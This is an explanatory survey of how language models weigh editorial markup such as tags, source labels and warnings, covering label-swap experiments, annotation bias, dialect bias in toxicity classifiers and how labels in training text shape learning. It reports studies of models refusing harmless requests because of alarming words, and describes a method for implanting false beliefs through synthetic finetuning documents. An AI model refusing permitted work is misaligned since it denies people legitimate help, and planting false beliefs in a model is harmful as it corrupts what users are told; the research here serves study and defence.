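# When language models defer to editorial markup instead of judging content themselves

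## Editorial markup and how deference to it is measured

People now use language models to assess writing as well as to produce it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked Deepseek Reasoner how far it agreed with a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign country. Its agreement was 85% when they attributed the statement to "a person" and 0% when they attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason for the 0% rating was that a Chinese author should hold to the One-China principle.

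The experimenters kept the statement the same both times and changed its editorial markup, which means any signal attached to content about how to take it. Examples include warnings, "disputed" tags on social media posts, retraction notices on scientific papers, labels that name an author or a source, and scores or verdicts left by earlier reviewers. Markup can also be inside the text itself, such as a hedge ("possibly", "I think"). Some markup, such as a retraction notice, gives a verdict on the content, while a source label leaves the reader to infer one. A model's content assessment is the judgment it reaches from the text itself, with no markup in view. A model defers when it gives markup more weight than the markup's reliability warrants, or lets markup replace its content assessment.

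Models can pick up habits about markup at several stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a model on large amounts of text, such as web pages and books. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and preference training uses comparisons between answers, usually made by people, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The trained model then works from a prompt, the text that a user or another program gives it, which may include a news story still tagged "disputed". A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, often in place of a human rater. Developers use model judges to rank other models, help train them and fill public leaderboards (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*), so the mistakes a judge makes by relying on a label can spread widely.

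### When a label deserves weight

Following a label is often right, because a label is evidence. A retraction notice usually means that somebody looked into a paper and found a serious problem, so a reader who cannot see the data learns a lot from it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a line that said a subject expert had chosen a particular option. The models got 49% right without the line, 85% when it named the correct option and 30% when it named a wrong one. The line therefore helps overall if the expert is right a little more than a third of the time, which is a low accuracy for an expert. An experiment that used only wrong labels would have missed this benefit.

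Bayes' rule gives the standard for how much weight is reasonable:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the content check × likelihood ratio of the label

The odds that a claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true. A likelihood ratio is how often a sign appears among false claims divided by how often it appears among true ones. A label that is equally common among both has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. Taking logarithms lets us add the terms for odds and likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses this form for a model that must guess which of two urns a chip came from. The paper adds the weight of the model's own chip to the weight of another party's report. The report's weight is zero if the model takes the reporter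 to be right half the time.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, among true claims and among false ones, the result of the check doesn't help predict whether the label is present. Suppose the tag comes from software that looks for excited wording, and the model's check also reacts to excited wording. Multiplying would then count the wording twice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives an arithmetic example of a related problem. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a calculator reports 137. A model that checks only the last digit finds nothing wrong, because both numbers end in 7, so passing that check is no evidence against this particular error.

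Some invented numbers show the standard at work. Half of a batch of claims are false. Moderators put a tag on 80% of the false claims and, by mistake, on 20% of the true ones. The model's own check, made without sight of the tag, fails 95% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. With 1,000 claims of each kind the result is:

| Tag and check | False claims | True claims | Probability of being false |
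|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, fails the check | 760 | 10 | 99% |
| Tagged, passes the check | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Untagged, fails the check | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| Untagged, passes the check | 10 | 760 | 1% |

When a tagged claim passes the check, the tag multiplies the odds that it is false by 4 (80 divided by 20) and the pass divides them by 19 (95 divided by 5). The resulting odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, compared with 80% based on the tag alone. When an untagged claim fails the check, the odds that it is false are 19 to 4, or about 83%, compared with 20% based on the missing tag alone. With these numbers, the model should follow the check whenever it conflicts with the tag or its absence, and the tag should only make the model more or less sure.

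That depends on the check being better than the tag. If the check failed 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, a tagged claim that passed would still be false with probability 63%, and the model should side with the moderators. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) gives a simple version of the rule for questions with two possible answers, which is that one should switch to the source's answer only if the source's chance of being right exceeds the strength of one's own prior belief. The source's rank is irrelevant under this rule, so an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90% should often change people's minds, while a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50% never should.

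Depending on the stakes, a tag can also be a reason to withhold a claim that is probably true. An editor who thinks that publishing one falsehood is as bad as withholding five true claims should withhold any claim with more than a one-in-six chance of being false. That includes the tagged claims that passed, which have a 17% chance of being false.

### Three errors

In the invented example, a model that relies only on the tags gets 400 of the 2,000 claims wrong, while a model that relies only on its own check gets 100 wrong. Of the 400 errors, 200 are true claims that the model rejects because moderators tagged them. The other 200 are false claims that it accepts because moderators left them untagged, though its own check would have caught 190 of them. The second kind of error is easy to overlook because the prompt contains nothing misleading.

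The third error is ignoring a correct label. A model that ignores all labels accepts 40 false claims that moderators had correctly labeled. At even stakes, though, a perfect reasoner would also accept those 40, because 190 true claims look the same. One wrong verdict on a labeled claim therefore proves little about how the model weighed the label. Training a model to distrust every label will also make it follow fewer wrong labels but ignore more correct ones. Kawada and Kellis describe the same tradeoff for outside evidence in general. A model that always defers to a source adopts all of its mistakes, while one that always resists loses whatever the source could have added.

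A model can weigh a source badly because it misjudges the source's reliability or because it doesn't act on its own judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then gave them a figure that a named news site had supposedly published and asked again. In one version, the models first had to rate the site's reliability. Their ratings agreed moderately with independent ratings of the same sites (a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect). The size of their revisions also correlated only moderately with their own ratings, at 0.46.

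### The label-swap test

A label-swap test checks whether a label affects a model's judgment by changing only the markup and keeping the text identical. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs of answers to questions from an online forum. In one run, a line under each pair dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950; another run swapped the dates. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was dated 2025 and in 42% when it was dated 1950. The answers stayed in the same order, so neither their quality nor a preference for the first answer can explain the gap.

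The verdict shift rate is the share of judgments that change when the labels are swapped but the content stays the same. Marioriyad and colleagues instead reported the difference between the two selection rates, which was 30 points in this case. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with six models, reports the same measure. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so with 72 and 42 picks out of 100, the number of pairs with a changed verdict could be anything from 30 to 86. It is probably nearer 30, since there is little reason to expect a date to shift verdicts in both directions, but only a pair-by-pair count would confirm this. Both papers also record the cue acknowledgment rate, which is how often a model's stated reasons mention the label it was shown.

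Experimenters can also vary the real source and the displayed source independently, which helps when some labels happen to be true. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports average scores of 4.92 and 4.91 for work that the prompt attributed to the judge itself, and 4.50 and 4.48 for work attributed to another author. The two scores in each pair are for different real authors, so the real author made almost no difference.

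Swapping one label for another shows a gap between their effects, but not which label moved the judgment. The experiment also needs a run with no markup to show how the model assesses the content alone. A run with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length helps too, because any added words might change an answer. Ravikiran and Vohra used a remark that the question came from an evaluation set as the irrelevant sentence. They did not report how often that remark alone led a model to choose the particular wrong option under test, and they acknowledge that their smallest effects therefore have no measured noise floor.

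Repeating the exact prompt is the most direct way to measure noise. Models often choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most likely word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, and Marioriyad and colleagues relied on this. But answers from commercial services still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load, which changes how many requests are processed together in a batch. The size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic.

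Some judges vary much more than others between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four model judges ten times each on identical input at temperature 0 and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. At temperature 1, with pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality, Yagubyan found that an average of 13.6% flipped. Some newer models also vary at temperature 0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave varying marks to the same law-exam essays, while Claude 4.6 Opus hardly varied.

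If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts after a label swap and 6% on an exact repeat, the label accounts for only about 2 points of the 8. The correction can be large. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that GPT-4o changed 11 of 50 answers when they renamed the answer options and 4 when they changed nothing. Random flips mostly cancel in a net difference, so they cannot explain the 30-point difference for dates. They might explain some smaller results in the same paper, such as the 3 points by which Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured answers labelled "human" over answers from an "unknown source".

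Even a well-controlled shift shows only that the label had an effect. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) observes that an expert label can rationally move a reader. Whether it moved the reader too far depends on how reliable such sources are on that kind of task. Experimenters usually assign labels without regard to the truth, so the labels are worthless as evidence within the experiment, but the model can't detect this. A label such as a recent date might well be a reason to prefer an answer about science.

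One way round the difficulty is to state the source's reliability in the prompt and compare the model's shift with the one Bayes' rule requires. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, using four-option questions and two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). This factor is 1 when r is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and below 1 when r is lower. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore raise the odds about 360-fold. On average, the odds rose by a factor of a little over 4 in Qwen and about 1.5 in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt stated that the source was never right. Larger models may do better, but Guo and colleagues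 tested only small ones because the method needs hundreds of runs per question.

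## How annotation bias teaches models to read cues instead of content

Developers often train models on texts that people have labelled, for example as abusive or acceptable. The labellers tend to work quickly and by habit, from short instructions. Annotation bias is a pattern in their labels that comes from the labellers or their instructions rather than from the property they were supposed to label.

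Suppose labellers sort 1,000 comments after reading instructions that warn them about insults. They mark most comments containing "stupid" as abusive, even ones like "I felt stupid", and they miss some cruelty in polite wording. This invented table compares their labels with the verdicts of a careful reader:

| Careful reader's verdict | Labelled abusive | Labelled acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "stupid", abusive | 120 | 0 |
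| Contains "stupid", harmless | 60 | 20 |
| No "stupid", abusive | 120 | 60 |
| No "stupid", harmless | 0 | 620 |

Training adjusts a model so that its predictions match the labels more often. A model that always matched the careful reader would contradict 120 labels, and one that looked only for "stupid" would contradict 140. The best rule is to flag every comment that contains the word and read the others carefully, which contradicts only 80. Training therefore pushes a model towards relying on the word, even if the model can judge the content perfectly. The resulting model is also harsher than the labellers, because it flags all 80 harmless comments containing "stupid", while they flagged 60.

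The word has become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training data without being the reason for it. Other cues can become shortcuts, such as a leaked verdict in a fact-checking system's evidence, or agreement with the user in preference data.

### Correct labels, telltale words

Models can learn shortcuts even when every label is correct. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed image captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

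Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. It should have done no better than guessing that label, because nobody can tell whether one sentence contradicts another without seeing both. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, compared with 35% for guessing.

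The workers' habits probably explain this. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave the sample answer "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words that best predicted the label.

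Models that saw both sentences also did much better when the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the answer. The best of three scored 93% on the SNLI questions that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 73% on the rest. The remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons. The model must still have made some use of the premise, because it scored far above chance on them.

Deleting the giveaway examples doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest spreading such words evenly across the labels instead. Replacing the human writers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on model-written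 data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave some of the same cues.

### Dialect and offensiveness

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a more harmful shortcut in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier they trained on that collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

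The correlation doesn't prove that the labellers were biased. The collection's creators had searched for tweets using a list of hate-speech terms, so its tweets in one dialect might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore tested the labelling itself with 1,351 tweets. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers said yes 43% of the time. A second group, who also saw a note on the tweet's dialect and instructions to consider what it implied about the author's race, said yes 33% of the time. The note is a piece of editorial markup, and it changed how people judged identical text. The experiment doesn't show which group was right, since some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

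The pattern extended beyond these collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all the classifiers tended to predict abuse more often for African American English. The choice of labellers also matters. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a popular toxicity detector's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

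Some classifiers still have this bias. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one widely used toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average. General-purpose language models also react to the dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models tended to continue African American English text in Standard American English. This is a stylistic preference and doesn't show that the models would rate the dialect as offensive.

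### Quoting a slur and using one

A slur is good evidence of abuse unless the writer is quoting it to object. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and models often confuse the two. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using replies to hateful or false posts. These replies often repeat what they reject, as when someone writes that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy".

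GPT-4 misclassified 9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. An older fake news classifier got 98% of the replies to misinformation wrong. GPT-4 made mistakes on 16% of the replies where it had failed a separate test of whether the words were used or mentioned, compared with 5% where it had passed.

Errors on replies to misinformation were more common when the reply contained words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA", and less common when it contained words such as "fake" and "lying". Errors were also more common in replies with quotation marks, even though the marks should help show that words are being mentioned rather than used. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of replies to misinformation that had quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't. The marks may not be the cause, because people tend to quote the harshest passages word for word.

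These replies contain their own markup, in phrases such as "the claim is inaccurate". A model that misses it is ignoring a correct label, the third error described earlier. Gligorić and colleagues prevented most of these mistakes with a prompt that explained the distinction between use and mention, gave examples and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the replies to hate, though its detection of real hate speech fell slightly, from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 could evidently tell use from mention in most of these cases, but often didn't without being told to.

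### Do prompted models follow the rule they are given?

The classifiers of 2018 and 2019 learned a task from a single dataset. A moderator can now write a rule in a prompt for a general-purpose model, which should make the quirks of any one dataset less important. But the model also learned about toxicity during training, and what it learned may conflict with the rule.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models three rules, one at a time. A text broke the appearance rule if it contained severe, repeated or dominant offensive wording. It broke the intention rule if the author endorsed harm, and the demonstration rule if it contained usable instructions or details for causing harm. Existing datasets don't label these rules separately, so the researchers used a method they call DECO. GPT-4.1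 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and procedural detail, and fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts. On a sample of 200 texts, DECO's verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

On a dataset of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that broke the appearance rule but only 33% of those that broke the intention rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% and 25%. Both models also flagged many texts that complied with the appearance rule, and their overall accuracy on that rule was only 63% and 57%. These compliant texts used very mild language, since a text complied only if GPT-4.1 had scored its wording 2 or less.

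The models also had trouble keeping the rules apart. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses a harmful intention but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 judged that it broke both the intention rule and the demonstration rule. For texts in a dataset of chatbot conversations that broke only one of these rules, no model got both verdicts right more than 17% of the time. The models would make these errors if they relied on alarming words, but also if they relied on a general impression that a text is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues did not change individual words, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

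*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages, using hateful sentences and closely matched harmless ones. For example, the systems had to distinguish "We fought hard for queer rights" from an attack containing the word "queer". In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse at this than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages, but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

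Researchers at Caltech examined more directly whose definition a model applies. Their summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of "You are awful at this", which is toxic by the standards of some gaming communities but isn't hate speech. In the full study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then compared the explanations with the official definitions of six datasets. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition also labelled that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets.

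Further instructions often failed to correct a model. Adding definitions, worked examples or automatically tuned prompts fixed 35% of the mistakes the models made when given only the name of the task, and 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence. The models did react to definitions, though. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the models marked too few messages as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Most broader definitions had the opposite effect. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong for the task.

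A "mistake" in this study is a disagreement with a dataset's labels, which may themselves contain annotation bias. One of the borrowed definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the official ones (82.6% against 82.0%). For some of the mistakes that resisted correction, the model's answer may have been better than the labellers'.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

Safety training can produce shortcuts in much the same way. Developers finetune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video", so this wording becomes correlated with refusal in the training data.

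In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the harmful part of training requests and keeping the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless requests. After finetuning on a mixture of harmful requests and general harmless ones, it refused 71%. It refused 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to be less like the originals.

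They then changed the harmless half of the training data. The finetuned model refused 96% of ordinary maths problems when that half consisted of about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1% when it consisted of 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones. Gururangan and colleagues had suggested this remedy of spreading the telltale wording across both labels, and its success is good evidence that the wording caused many of the refusals. However, it also made the model comply with more harmful requests (8% instead of 1% on one test). Commercial developers use larger and more varied training mixtures, so their models may be much less affected.

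A single word can affect whether a safety-trained model refuses a harmless prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that eight fairly small models tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The method is close to a label-swap test, but it changes a word instead of a label. Its main weakness is that language models, not people, checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

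In one of the eight models, adding a strongly alarming word to the end of a harmless prompt raised refusals by 37 points. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because in nearly all the refusals the model treated the extra word as part of the request, and adding a violent term to a question arguably does change the question.

With the strongest models, many refusals of harmless requests come from a separate filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier blocked 17% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6%. Some of this blocking is deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers on its Fable 5.1 model, and that they will continue to block some harmless uses.

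The subject of a request can also matter more than its wording. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time when asked harmless questions about biological research, while Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of the whole test set, including the riskier questions. The test set had only 12 harmless questions, each asked five times. A gap this large probably reflects developers' different policies on biology more than different reactions to particular words.

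### A telltale word is not a flag

The word "vaccine" in a reply predicts a label in some datasets, but nobody writes it to tell readers that the reply is false. A "disputed" tag is a verdict that somebody deliberately attached. Experiments on words can show that models learn shortcuts, but they don't measure how much weight models give to such a verdict.

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models homepage text from 2,302 news sites and asked them to rate each site's reliability and list the words on the page that had decided the rating. For sites the models rated unreliable, the lists often included "Trump", "deep state" and "natural cures". The models may have used these words as shortcuts, but the words may also be reasonable evidence if unreliable sites use them more often. A model's list also may not match what influenced its rating. The experiment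 did not add or remove human warnings about the sites, so it cannot show whether such warnings would change the ratings.

A "disputed" tag is often good evidence about a claim, but if tagged claims in the training data are usually false, a model could learn to react to the tag alone. To find out whether this happens, researchers need training texts in which some tagged claims are true and some untagged ones are false.

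## What models learn from warnings and tags in their training text

Wikipedia editors attach maintenance tags to passages that are speculative, contradict each other or have other problems, but the tags don't reliably separate true claims from false ones. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) checked 261 contradiction tags and confirmed 130. They also note that people who prepare Wikipedia for pretraining typically remove the tags and keep the passages. One flagged article gave both two and three as the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. A model trained on the cleaned article would see both numbers but not the flag. A model can miss a retraction notice in the same way if its training data include only the original paper.

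Whether the tags would have helped depends on how markup affects what models learn in training. A model might learn less from a flagged passage, or it might learn the passage just as well and separately learn that such passages are often flagged.

### Learning which tag to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can work out from its training data that one tag is more reliable than another. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". Short definitions linked aliases to people, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could not know from pretraining what the tags meant.

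They then finetuned Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. If the definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. One might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the UK.
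2. The model trained on new definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage had no questions and answers, so nothing in it showed which definitions were right.

Finally, the researchers asked questions about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every new definition were true. The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. Only the tag differed systematically between the two groups of definitions, so this is a label-swap test applied to training text. Treating the tags differently did not help the model predict the text in the second stage, so it must have carried the habit over from the first. Earlier training therefore changed how much the model learned from later training, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

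The researchers describe the effect as small but significant, and they plot its size without giving a number. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because larger models know more. A model can only notice that "abc" is wrongly defined as Socrates if it knows that Socrates didn't live in the UK.

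The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed definitions according to whether they matched the answers. It relied on the tags more as they became more reliable. At 95% reliability, it absorbed definitions with the reliable tag that contradicted the answers more than definitions with the unreliable tag that matched them.

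That last result is a clear case of deference, because the model preferred the tagged definition even though all five answers about each alias in the training data contradicted it. A careful reader would have believed the answers. This may have been hard for the model because the answers were in separate training examples, while the tag was next to the definition.

It is less clear whether the model learned to trust one tag or to distrust the other. When the researchers added definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen, it was better at naming the people in those definitions than the people in definitions with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the result reversed when they merged the two stages into one.

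The tag seems to affect what the model stores, not how it later uses that information. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect which tag had accompanied an alias's definition. The probe failed while the model was answering questions about the alias, so the model was probably not recalling the tag and then deciding whether to use the definition. If so, the model could not later report that a fact came from a source it had learned to treat as unreliable. But the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions, so this result may depend on the format.

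Differences in the training updates support the same conclusion. Each training example changes the model's parameters slightly. For definitions with the reliable tag, this change was more similar to the one the matching questions and answers would have produced, so learning such a definition also moved the model towards the right answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are not sure what causes this similarity, and they used only artificial datasets.

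### False documents with a warning attached

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that warnings in plain English often made little difference, even though they should be easier to learn from than a random string because the model has already learned what the words mean.

The researchers were studying how to implant false beliefs in a model. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered questions and did tasks as though the claim were true. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd, and included that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 and that gravity follows an inverse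 cube law, which the paper classes as "egregious".

In an appendix, the researchers describe adding a notice to the top of every document stating that the text was synthetic and had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the parts that were wrong. Both notices weakened the implanted belief when the claim was egregious, but had little or no effect when it was more plausible. A more conspicuous notice, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

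When the researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily identified the notice and recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training or use it and absorb the claims anyway.

This result is less surprising given that the model is trained to predict each next word of a document. If a document describes a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, knowing that law helps the model predict the text, with or without a notice at the top. The notice should affect what the model says outside such documents, but the training set contains no examples of that.

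Naming sources in the training documents also made little difference, although a source's name in a prompt can greatly change a model's judgment, as the statement about Taiwan showed. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the implanted belief stayed about as strong. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it often made the documents more generic too, so the loss of apparent authority may not be the cause.

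### Telling the model to pretend

A third version of the warning worked much better. The researchers replaced the documents with user-assistant conversations that reinforced the false claim. Each conversation began with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt contained the false story, a statement that it was false and an instruction to pretend that it was true. When the researchers removed this prompt after training, the model did not answer as though the claim were true, even if the claim was plausible.

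Further runs helped to show which ingredient mattered:

| Training text | Warning | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The content is false | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Conversations | The content is false | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Documents | Pretend that the content is true | No belief in egregious claims; weaker belief in others on a harder test |
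| Conversations | Pretend that the content is true | No belief in any type of claim |

The harder test showed the model a true and a false account side by side and asked which was more likely. Conversations alone made little difference, and the instruction to pretend was only partly effective in documents, but combining the two completely prevented the model from believing the false account.

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction led the model to play a role, so training changed how it behaved in that role but not its ordinary answers. With a plain notice, the model had no such role, so training changed its ordinary answers.

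Another possible explanation is that the system prompt contained the false story, so the model could take its answers from the prompt and had less need to store the story in its parameters. The longer notice on the documents also summarised the story but did not prevent the belief, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, the documents contained far more detail than a summary could cover. Conversations with the story in the system prompt but no instruction to pretend would help decide between the two explanations.

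In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues put the same short, meaningless tag at the start of every false document and added web pages to the training data. Models finetuned with neither often brought up the implanted claim in answers on distantly related topics. Models finetuned with both did so much less, but they still treated the claim as true when it was relevant. Markup in training text can therefore change when a model mentions a claim without changing whether it accepts it.

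### Labelling training text on purpose

Some researchers add labels to training text to make models safer or to train them with less data. In an early example, Korbak, Shi and colleagues used conditional training to reduce offensive output (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023). They scored every sentence in 1.95 million documents with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score. They then trained a small model on the marked text and had it write new text after a "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

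The model thus learned from toxic sentences without reproducing them by default. Adding the markers only in finetuning, after ordinary pretraining, was much less effective. The same classifier supplied the labels and scored the output, so if it wrongly treated a dialect as offensive, the model would learn to avoid the dialect and the score would improve. The experiment concerned the style of the model's writing and did not test whether the model disbelieved claims in sentences marked "bad".

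Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how labels affect the facts a model stores. They trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful biographies, each of which appeared 100 times in training. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so each appeared very rarely. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put a special marker before every useful biography, the junk reduced it by only a factor of two.

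Nobody told the models what the marker meant. They learned to prioritize the marked text because learning it helped in training. The "useful" biographies were the ones repeated frequently, and they were no more accurate than the junk ones.

On real web pages, the most successful label has been the site's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put this address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then did as well on a set of tests as one trained in the ordinary way on 50% more text. The researchers left the addresses out for the last tenth of training. Without this step, the model came to depend on the addresses and averaged only 50.3% on questions asked without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training.

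Training with web addresses also made the model sensitive to them in prompts. On the same set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of a 4chan message board. Choosing a suitable address for each type of test raised the average score of a model trained without addresses only from 55.7% to 55.8%, which suggests that the sensitivity came from the labelled training text.

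Gao and colleagues got the same average score, 56.7%, when they replaced every address with a random string. The addresses evidently help by showing which documents come from the same place, rather than by identifying reputable sites. The model may use this grouping to work out which sources are worth learning from, as models could with the random tags of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, or the grouping may help it organise what it learns without any judgment of quality. Gao and colleagues consider both explanations possible. They trained only one model per condition, so small differences between their scores mean little.

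Explicit quality labels have a more mixed record. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained without labels on 100 billion, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. The scores were automatic ratings of how educational each page was, rounded to whole numbers. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings with one more digit, and these sped up training about as much as addresses did. Giving the model both labels brought no further gain by the end of training.

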